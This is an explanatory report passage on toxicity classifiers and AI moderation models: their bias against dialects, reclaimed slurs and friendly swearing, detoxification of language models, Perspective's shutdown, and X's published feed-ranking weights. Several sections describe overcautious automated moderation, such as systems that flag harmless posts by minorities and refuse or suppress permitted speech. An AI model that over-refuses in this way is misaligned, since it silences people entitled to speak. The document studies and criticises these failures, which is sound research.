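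A more common way to judge a classifier is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC can miss bias completely if it is computed separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an invented classifier that gives inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short". Among those comments, the toxic ones still tend to score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall" or "average". When all the comments are pooled, the AUC drops to 0.79 because some harmless comments containing "short" outscore toxic comments from the other groups. The pooled AUC is the relevant one for a website because it applies the same threshold to all comments.

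A word count can suggest which terms to test. In Jigsaw's Wikipedia data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Black" would not have stood out, since it appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments. Yet *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), which sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, found that the services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. A count only covers the data it comes from, and a company that buys its classifier will seldom have the training data.

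Dialect bias is harder to test for. *Lost in Moderation* also recounts a 2019 finding by Maarten Sap and others that features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech than features of white-aligned English did. A test can compare false-alarm rates on harmless posts in each dialect, but raters must first decide which posts are harmless. If they mistake the dialect for rudeness, as some raters do, a classifier with the same bias will look accurate. The test therefore needs labels from people who know the dialect.

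The same goes for groups that use insults playfully. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", which LGBTQ people use among themselves to cope with hostility. A score based on the literal meaning of the insults penalises speech that helps the people who use it. According to USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), later research by Dorn and colleagues found that tweets by non-binary users were more likely to be wrongly classed as toxic, and that tweets from less represented gender groups scored higher for toxicity.

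Newer systems also struggle to tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each use as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the community's majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions of both uses. Nearly every system did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black communities.

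This test is partly unfair to the systems. The community members were asked to suppose that the writer belonged to the group, which a filter normally can't know. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed use, was designed to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Llama Guard 3's results are harder to excuse. Its written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which reclaimed slurs don't do. It still flagged them at high rates, particularly the racist and homophobic ones, even though it had performed steadily on HateCheck's swearing.

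### Harm in polite words

Hostile posts without swearing or slurs are harder to collect, because there is no keyword to search for. Classifiers also seem to do worst on them. In the REACT sentences that Ye and colleagues used, Perspective flagged 60% of the hateful ones with profanity and 13% of those without. It was also right on 95% of the harmless sentences with profanity, but it flagged very little overall, so this is weak evidence that it can tell swearing from harm.

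*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in AutoMod, a tool that the live-streaming site Twitch offers streamers to hold back unwanted chat messages. In channels only they could see, the researchers had bots post messages from four research datasets and recorded what AutoMod stopped at its strictest setting. It caught 22% of the hateful messages overall and 6.8% in the two datasets of implicit hate, which expresses contempt without slurs or open abuse. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that had got through, AutoMod stopped all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to explain something or encourage people.

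The 22% figure needs careful interpretation because one of the datasets was designed to fool hate classifiers. Twitch also seems to remove some messages with slurs before they reach AutoMod, so AutoMod's results don't cover all of Twitch's moderation. But the experiment with added slurs is convincing, because the messages were hateful before and after, and only the slurs changed AutoMod's decision.

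Classifiers catch some veiled insults. Perspective's identity-attack score caught 85% of the cases that Röttger and colleagues call implicit, such as "[group] belong in a zoo", but those sentences are short, name their target and are barely implicit. Much ableism (prejudice against disabled people) sounds like a compliment. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 175 ableist comments, partly by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about them, and 25 that weren't ableist. They had 130 disabled people rate the comments' toxicity on a ten-point scale. "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" got an average of 8.4 from the disabled raters and 2.6 from Google's Gemini.

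Disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average score of 7.1, and raters without disabilities gave them 6.0. Four language models averaged between 5.3 and 6.9. Perspective and two other toxicity classifiers averaged 4.0 or less. The paper contains two different sets of averages for the classifiers, but both are low. The raters' and Perspective's averages aren't strictly comparable, because the raters judged how severe a comment was, which Perspective's score doesn't measure.

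Rank order is a fairer basis for comparing the models with the raters, because adjusting a threshold doesn't change it. The language models lose their advantage on this measure. Their rank correlations with the disabled raters ran from 0.36 to 0.51, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with 0.36 for Perspective and 0.57 for OpenAI's moderation classifier. The figures may be based on slightly different sets of comments, but nothing in them suggests that the language models were better at recognizing ableism, even though their average scores were closer to the raters'. Claude and Llama also gave ableism scores of 6 or more to a comment explaining that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism, while the disabled raters gave it 1.3.

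*Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) tests indirectly for the same problem with misogyny. It compares a language model further trained on posts from r/Incels, a forum that Reddit banned in 2017, with one further trained on r/ForeverAlone, where lonely men discuss similar troubles with much less hatred of women. A good measure should rate the r/Incels model's output as worse. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on part of Perspective's data, gave mixed results, and on one measure it rated the r/Incels model as less toxic than the same model before the further training. Scoring the output with a list of misogynist terms, drawn up by researchers who study such forums, ranked the two models correctly.

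A word list detected misogyny better than the classifier because experts had chosen its words for that purpose. But these results were preliminary and came from two forums, and a word list can't distinguish misogyny from a post that quotes it to object.

Stronger models also miss hostility. In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to flag comments written with harmful intent, whatever the wording. On Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 found 33% of them and Gemini 25%. Both models were still more than 90% accurate, because few of the comments were hostile in this sense. On a dataset from OpenAI with more open abuse, GPT-5.2 found 90% and Gemini 80%. An operator who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

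### If a person makes the final decision

Surge AI concedes that marking all profanity as toxic "can make perfect sense" for a first filter that leaves the decision to people. Some operators, such as those running a site for children, want to detect even friendly swearing, so a classifier that has learned to detect swearing instead of harm still suits their purpose.

Even with human review, biased scores can lead to unequal treatment, sometimes in favor of the people whose comments score too high. Dixon and colleagues consider a site that reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. If harmless comments with the word "gay" score too high, reviewers reach them sooner and publish them earlier than other comments. If the site publishes comments in batches, the bias may have no effect.

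On a site with 10,000 posts a day that contain swearing, a tenth of them toxic, a filter with Surge AI's rates would flag 6,360 posts, of which 870 would be toxic. Reviewers would have to read 64% of the posts to catch 87% of the toxic ones. That is better than reading posts at random, but not by enough to justify much confidence in the filter.

Companies also use filters to protect reviewers. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) describes moderation as generally low-paid and emotionally disturbing work, and describes automated systems as both flagging content for people to check and, ideally, keeping disturbing content away from them. When a filter keeps content away from reviewers, nobody corrects its false alarms, so the argument for tolerating them no longer applies.

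Human review also doesn't catch the classifier's misses if reviewers read only flagged posts. In the example, 130 toxic posts with swearing and most of the polite abuse would stay below the threshold. To estimate how much they are missing, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the posts that the classifier passed.

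## Repairing a classifier, and what happens when its score becomes a target

A classifier may flag harmless comments for containing a word that appeared mostly in hostile comments in its training data. The obvious repair is to add harmless examples of that word. Dixon and colleagues tried this with a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing over-flagged words such as "gay", enough to lower the toxic share of examples with each word to the dataset average. They didn't need to label the passages because encyclopedia text is almost never toxic (a check of 1,000 found 99.5% harmless). Because toxic comments tend to be short, the team also balanced the examples within each range of lengths.

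The repair partly worked. The false positive equality difference, which adds up how far each word's false-alarm rate lies from the overall rate, fell from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding 4,620 random passages from the same articles instead gave 77.7, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not the extra data. The measure covers 51 words, each contributing at most 1, so a single model can't score above 51. The published totals are therefore presumably sums over all ten training runs of each model. If so, the average gap per word shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The AUC on ordinary comments stayed at 0.96.

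This method only fixes words that somebody has thought to list, and Dixon and colleagues listed words for groups of people, not swear words. Friendly swearing is also much harder to collect than harmless uses of "gay" because it rarely appears in encyclopedia articles. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 comments with swearing are toxic, compared with 12.5% of all comments. To bring the toxic share of comments with swearing down to 12.5%, a developer would need another 540 friendly ones, and the dataset has only 20.

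### Making a model ignore swearing

A classifier that ignores swearing loses useful information. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how much in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using 86,000 tweets, of which raters had labelled 32,000 toxic. An ordinary classifier trained on these tweets flagged 65% of the harmless ones that contained swear words, close to the 61% that Surge AI found for Perspective. Yet its F1 score on all tweets with swearing was 0.97. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of toxic texts caught) into one number between 0 and 1. The score was so high because raters had labelled nearly all of the tweets with swearing toxic, so there were few harmless ones for the classifier to get wrong.

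To weaken the shortcut, Zhou and colleagues first trained a simple model using only how often certain words occurred in each tweet, then trained the full classifier in combination with it. Since the simple model already accounted for the swear words, training pushed the full classifier toward other features. After training, they discarded the simple model. The full classifier alone flagged 44% of the harmless tweets with swearing, down from 65%, but its F1 score on all tweets fell from 0.92 to 0.86.

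Some of that loss may come from labelling errors in the test data. The researchers found many, and a classifier that no longer reproduces raters' mistakes scores lower when tested against them. But a false-alarm rate of 44% is still bad. The debiased models also remained poor at spotting insults without swearing, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell", though they did better than the ordinary model.

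Discarding the easiest training examples hardly helped. This method assumes that models pick up shortcuts from examples they learn too easily. Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of selecting a third of the tweets to train on, and the false-alarm rate on harmless swearing stayed between 60% and 68%. The easy tweets gave the lowest rate, even though swearing and the toxic label were most closely associated in them. Weakening that association in the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on it less.

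Correcting the labels worked better than debiased training, at least for dialect. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite tweets in African American English into white-aligned English. If raters had labeled the original toxic but a classifier labeled the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. They relabeled 954 tweets this way, 12% of those labeled toxic in that dialect. The share of harmless tweets in African American English that were flagged as toxic dropped from 16.8% to 12.7%, and F1 fell by less than one point out of 100. Debiased training of the kind used for swear words had only brought the rate down to 16.1%.

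Zhou and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice. When they checked 50 of the changed labels by hand, they agreed with 84%. GPT-3 also sometimes removed the swearing along with the dialect. It turned "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" into "Retweet if you like this!", which suggests that relabelling could help with friendly swearing too, but they did not test that. They recommend hiring raters who know the dialect, which is a safer way to repair the labels.

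### Choosing whose judgement to predict

Better raters still disagree, and a single label per comment hides the disagreement. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes a model that predicts how each rater would judge a comment. The operator picks a jury of raters, and the model combines their predicted verdicts. If half the jurors belong to the group that a comment is about, the jury can flag a slur that most readers don't recognise.

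The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that learns one combined label. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore matters, but there is no neutral standard for judging whether the new verdicts were better. The approach also needs training data that record who gave each rating, which many datasets leave out. The jurors are simulated, so if the model predicts a small group's ratings poorly, giving that group more seats increases the effect of those errors.

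### Writing the policy down

None of these repairs shows the classifier the policy its labellers used to decide what counts as toxic. It has to infer that policy from what the flagged texts have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released for public download in October 2025, take a written policy along with the text and return a verdict with their reasoning. An operator who wants to allow friendly swearing can add a sentence to the policy instead of collecting thousands of examples.

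OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well two such models follow policies. The larger one scored 46.3% on a test that gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. The general model it was built from scored 32.5%. This scoring is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model with 86% accuracy on each would score only about 47%. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 of 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 of GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger general model.

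OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its reasoning models, and that these models are too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. Internally, it uses small, fast classifiers to select the content its reasoning model checks. The reasoning model can clear a friendly post that the small classifier flagged for swearing, but it never receives a polite attack that the small classifier missed.

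Sources disagree about whether two older families of moderation models, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, belong in the same group. Hartmann and colleagues describe them as taking their definition from a prompt, while OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes them as having built-in definitions and fixed categories. OpenAI is promoting its own product here, but an independent test of Llama Guard supports its description. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave Bluesky's written policy to general models and to models trained specifically for safety. They compared the models' verdicts on 1,000 random Bluesky posts with their own:

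| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama 4, the general model it was compared with, and Shieldstral did worse than Mistral. Llama Guard's F1 was only 0.14 when it used its own categories instead of Bluesky's policy, so it did respond to the policy, but not enough. Training a model for one set of rules seems to make it worse at applying others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found the same with images, where models trained on a policy at either extreme of a five-level scale performed much worse under the other policies. Adding policy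 texts to the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. In *UniGuard* (2026), it raised a small model's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with similar policies, but barely helped on two others.

Shieldstral was designed to apply any policy, and *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 91.3% on a test of that ability. Much of the difference between that score and its result on the random posts comes from how common harmful posts are. Majumdar and colleagues also measured an F1 of 0.91 for Shieldstral on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% of which were harmful. Shieldstral flagged a third of the random posts, though only 2.7% were harmful. An operator who tests a moderation model on mostly harmful posts will learn very little about how it handles ordinary traffic.

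The comparison with Bluesky's own system has three weaknesses. Only about 27 posts (2.7%) were harmful, so a few different verdicts would change the figures noticeably. Six of the nine labels that Bluesky mainly uses are for sexual content, gore and self-harm, so a good overall score doesn't show that a model can judge rudeness. And the researchers, rather than professional moderators, decided the correct answers. Still, Bluesky's system missed nearly nine in ten of the harmful posts, and many labels would have to be wrong for that to be a good result.

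### Who writes the policy

Hartmann and colleagues argue that a written policy moves the choice of definition to whoever writes it. Jigsaw chose one definition of toxicity for everyone who used Perspective. With a policy prompt, a drag performers' forum and a children's game can each have their own, which is a clear improvement if the people who write them know their communities. But the writer also decides whether a reclaimed slur counts as abuse, and the people who use the word may have no say. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) presents a system in which a language model, rather than a person, drafts the policy from a short definition using web search.

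Where a policy is ambiguous, the verdict depends on which model applies it. Majumdar and colleagues studied cases where two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, reached different verdicts under the same policy. In one common type of disagreement, Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe. Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions to it. When two of the researchers reviewed these cases, they agreed on which verdict was better only 40% of the time. The models didn't have the rules that Bluesky's human moderators follow for rudeness, because Bluesky doesn't publish them, but more rules probably wouldn't settle every case.

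With only short definitions of each label, the models flagged far too much. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. But GPT-5.2 raised many false alarms over swearing even when Zhang and colleagues told it to excuse mild or joking uses. An operator who switches to a written policy therefore still needs the tests with friendly swearing and polite hostility, and should repeat them whenever the policy or the model changes.

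### Training language models towards a low score

Perspective was built to score comments written by people. From about 2020, researchers also used it to judge text written by language models, and then to change the models to improve their scores. The standard test was RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. Each sentence is split into a beginning and an ending. A researcher gives the beginning to a language model, has it write 25 continuations, and scores them with Perspective. Researchers often report the share of beginnings for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

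In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried to reduce that share in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. One method was to remove every training document with a Perspective score above some limit. The strictest limit, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Another was to filter the output. The model generated up to four continuations, and a separate toxicity classifier chose one that it scored as harmless. They also tried steering the model away from toxic text during generation.

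Every treatment lowered the scores. The share of harmless prompts with at least one high-scoring continuation was 44% for the ordinary model, 17% after the strictest training filter, and 1% with the output filter added. People who read samples also found the text less toxic on average after each treatment. In that respect the outcome was better than in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study of over-optimised reward models, where the judge's score eventually fell.

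After strong detoxification, human raters considered most of the continuations that still had a Perspective score above 0.75 harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". To illustrate how this can happen, suppose 100 continuations score high, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless mentions of gay people. If detoxification removes 90% of the toxic ones but only half of the harmless ones, 8 toxic and 10 harmless continuations remain. Most high scores are now false alarms, even though the classifier hasn't changed, and trying to lower the score further will mostly remove harmless text.

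The models also became worse at predicting text, and more so for some groups than for others. With the strictest filter, the model predicted ordinary web text about as well as one with less than a third of its parameters. The decline was larger for text about female actors than male ones, and for tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, the decline was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the model had predicted best before filtering.

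Perspective's scores also showed a gap between dialects that human raters did not find. When Welbl and colleagues gave the filtered model tweets to continue, 22% of those in African American English led to at least one continuation with a high score, compared with 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters judged 2% of the continuations of African American English tweets toxic and 4% of the others, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who relied on Perspective might have filtered harder to close the gap.

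In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar damage in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They used labels from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data instead of aiming at Perspective scores directly, so their results concern those labels more than Perspective itself. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, where higher is worse. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority.

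Xu and colleagues used another method that let them vary the strength of the detoxification. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Nobody would deploy a model in that state, but the gap grew with strength for every method they tested. Part of the general decline came from training on news comments and testing on tweets. That mismatch doesn't explain why the decline was so much steeper for some tweets than for others. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training labels, in which minority terms and African American English too often appear with the label "toxic".

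These experiments used small models, and at least some developers have since moved on to other methods. OpenAI, for example, reports that its main models now learn its written safety policies directly. The sizes of the effects are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. If a filter mistakes harmless text about a group for abuse, a model trained on the remaining text gets less of that group's ordinary language.

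### One tool at every stage

Welbl and colleagues had human raters who could contradict Perspective, but much other research relied on Perspective alone. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Apart from 18 critiques, 83 papers compared other classifiers with it, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate such models. The last three groups, 140 papers in all, used Perspective as their measuring instrument, so its errors went directly into their findings.

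The problem is worst when the same tool is used at several stages. Researchers used Perspective's scores as labels for new datasets, trained classifiers or language models on those labels, and then evaluated the results with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Suppose Perspective scores sentences containing the word "gay" as more toxic than they are. A filter based on it removes many of them from the training data, so the language model writes about gay people less often and gets a better toxicity score on the benchmark. None of the checks reveal that the sentences were harmless, because they all repeat Perspective's original error.

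Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. They acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative, and they don't report how many of the 241 papers went through the whole loop. Welbl and colleagues' work shows why the practice is tempting. They explain in a footnote that they filtered their training data with Perspective because it came closest to the target of the automatic evaluation. They deliberately used a different classifier for the output filter, but they trained it on Civil Comments, whose labels also came from Jigsaw. Even their human raters worked from an adapted version of Perspective's instructions. Such raters can reveal where the model misapplies Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, but they are unlikely to reveal a problem with the idea itself.

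The same problem affects tests of classifiers. If a new dataset is labeled using Jigsaw's rating form, Perspective can score well on it by predicting how raters fill in the form, even if the form is a poor measure of whether a comment drives people away.

### Scores that changed between versions

Repairing a classifier changes its scores, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to compare results over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, without version numbers, and warned users that it couldn't announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores dated from before September 2020. When they rescored the same texts in February 2023, the number of prompts that counted as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe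 this as a 49% reduction, though their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way.

The lower scores may well have been more accurate, since false alarms were a known weakness of the older model. But the change undermined comparisons with earlier scores. HELM, a large public benchmark run from Stanford, scored each language model's output with Perspective when it added the model, and kept that score. Models added at different times had therefore been measured with different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models got a new value and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd, even though the text being scored was the same.

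The changes were mostly small, and the scores of the least toxic models hardly changed. The changes were larger in detoxification research. One method's published average worst-case toxicity was 33.2%, but the same text scored 23.6% only months later. Researchers often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers instead of recomputing them, so a new method could beat the old ones without being any better if it was scored with a version of Perspective that gave lower scores. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the text their models wrote, record the date of scoring, and always score old and new text together.

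### What should replace Perspective

That advice will no longer apply once Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, falling demand for a separate tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's turn to new challenges. It offers no help with moving to another service. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, so many websites will have to find a substitute and test it from scratch, because a threshold of 0.9 on Perspective can't be carried over to another classifier's scale.

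Researchers lose the ability to score new text in the same way as old text, or to check a published result. To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They also propose ten requirements for a successor that researchers would run themselves:

| Requirement | What a successor should do | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
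| Reproducibility | Give every version a permanent name and record how each score came about | Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Researchers used toxicity scores to measure hate speech and political incivility |
| Context | Take account of the speaker, the target and the conversation, and report when these are missing | It scored each text in isolation |
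| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree | The score reflected the model's confidence on an artificially balanced dataset |
| Languages | Test and report each language separately | An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, and the same insult in English 0.97 |
| Independence | Keep the tool open source, free of any vendor and separate from what it evaluates | The same tool filtered training data and graded the resulting models |
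| Transparency | Open the model, data and rating instructions to outside audit | Outsiders could measure biases but not trace their causes |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with the communities affected, and keep a record of disagreement | Jigsaw set the definition and merged raters' answers into one label |
| Accountability | Have outsiders audit it continuously, and publish the findings and fixes | Jigsaw did not announce every change to the model |
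| Sustainability | Spread the funding over several institutions | One company's decision ended the service |

No existing classifier meets even the first two together, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity from its training data. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and OpenAI can likewise change the model behind it. With models that follow a written policy, users can state what they want to measure, but they seldom track prompt versions. That problem looks the easiest to solve, since a researcher can save a copy of an open model together with the policy, the threshold and the date.

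Some of the requirements conflict. A frozen version makes results comparable but misses more and more new slurs and coded language over time, so a successor would need to keep old versions running beside new ones. Taking account of speakers and targets means storing personal data about the people most exposed to abuse. Hartmann and colleagues haven't built or costed such a tool, and they admit that there is no lasting way to fund one.

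Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and rating guidelines before the shutdown, and suggest that it could pass the project to a group able to maintain it. Meta made a similar transfer in 2022, when it gave Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it. Without Perspective's models, nobody will be able to find out how it would have scored text that isn't already in an archive.

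## Choosing what a feed should maximise

Feeds learn mostly from what users do, because a social media company can't pay people to judge whether each post is worth reading for each of several hundred million users, the way Jigsaw could pay people to judge whether a comment was toxic. Engineers still have to choose which actions count and how much weight to give each. If they choose badly, the feed will be bad even if the model predicts every action perfectly.

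### How a post gets its place

Most large platforms rank posts in roughly the same way, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (2023). X is the easiest to describe because it has published much of its code. When a user opens the For You feed, the software first collects a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model called Phoenix then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. It makes about sixty separate predictions per post, most of them probabilities of actions such as liking, replying, copying the link or muting the author, and it learned to make them from records of past behaviour. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by their totals:

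score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action and w₁ is its weight, and so on for the other actions. Actions that suggest the user dislikes a post have negative weights. The software selects 50 posts and shows 35, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code that X published in August 2026. It selects 15 extra because a later check for rule violations may remove some.

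Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of tapping "not interested". In August the weights for these actions were 0.5, 5 and about −43, so the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or 0.057. The reply adds as much to the score as the like, though it is only a tenth as likely, and the 0.1% chance of a "not interested" tap nearly cancels either one.

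X's formula applies each weight to the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not to the number of times people have already taken it. The probability of a report is usually tiny, and according to a comment in X's code, rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the score. After the August release, people divided the weight of a report (−234) by that of a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Mass reporting doesn't directly subtract points from a post, though the reports may affect later predictions or trigger other systems.

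X adjusts each post's total score before sorting. It multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. If an author has several posts among the candidates, the highest-scoring one keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. A user might enjoy any one of an author's eight posts without wanting to read all eight in a row, and the formula can't account for this because the model scores each post separately.

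X can't learn from any of this whether the user was glad to see a post. The problem of angry replies comes from treating all replies as one kind of action and giving that action a positive weight. Better predictions can't fix this, because a post that is certain to get a furious reply still earns the full weight for a reply.

### The weights X has published

Narayanan considers the engagement weights the most important thing Twitter revealed when it first released its code in March 2023. The company changed them too often to keep them in the code, so it had to publish them separately. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75.

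X released code again in January 2026, but John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The much fuller August release included the weights, and Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, said that outsiders could run some of the systems, including the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to make them harder to evade.

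The August figures below come from JOPR and Social Media Today. The December figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. A dash marks a weight that isn't in Mick's list.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Replying to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
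| Replying to any other post | 5 | – |
| Sharing the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 | – |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Blocking the author | −31 | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 | −56 |
| Muting the author | −59 | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

X has raised the penalty for "not interested" four times since August, from 43.2 to 55.72 points. Mick presents the latest rise as a harsher penalty, which is true relative to a reply or a copied link. But X also raised the weight of a like, so the penalty fell from about 86 times a like's weight to 79 times. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so a change in a single weight is easy to misread.

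The table's row for mutual follows, users who follow each other, appears to be the boost for friends' posts that Nikita Bier credited with cutting ragebait. Bier called it fifteenfold, but the August code adds 15 points to the usual 5, which makes the weight four times as large. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), the stated reason for the mutual-follow boost that Bier announced in July was that users saw too few friends in their replies, which made the reply section feel like a battleground with strangers. The bonus applies only to the predicted reply, so it does little for a friend's post that the user would read without replying.

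X has since added an automated check that labels posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click. X says its ranking ignores predicted replies to posts labelled for reply bait. Mick found that the software now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates, but the final setting that turns the rule on isn't in the public code, so the rule may not be in force yet. It also seems aimed at posts that ask for a response, so a post that simply makes strangers angry may not get the label. X has built a separate 70% cut, which the code calls "negativity", for strangers' posts with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or unusually many link clicks, but has left it switched off.

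Outsiders also can't confirm that the live feed uses the published weights, so although the weights are good evidence of what X says it values, they are somewhat weaker evidence of what any user sees.

### From clicks to stars

YouTube has changed its target more openly than most platforms, and each change was meant to fix a fault in the previous target. Its recommendations at first relied heavily on clicks. Users click before seeing a video, so a click shows only that the title and thumbnail looked appealing. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video that promises match footage, finds somebody talking about the match in a bedroom, then tries another video and finds the same. Both clicks count as successes, although neither video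 was what the fan wanted.

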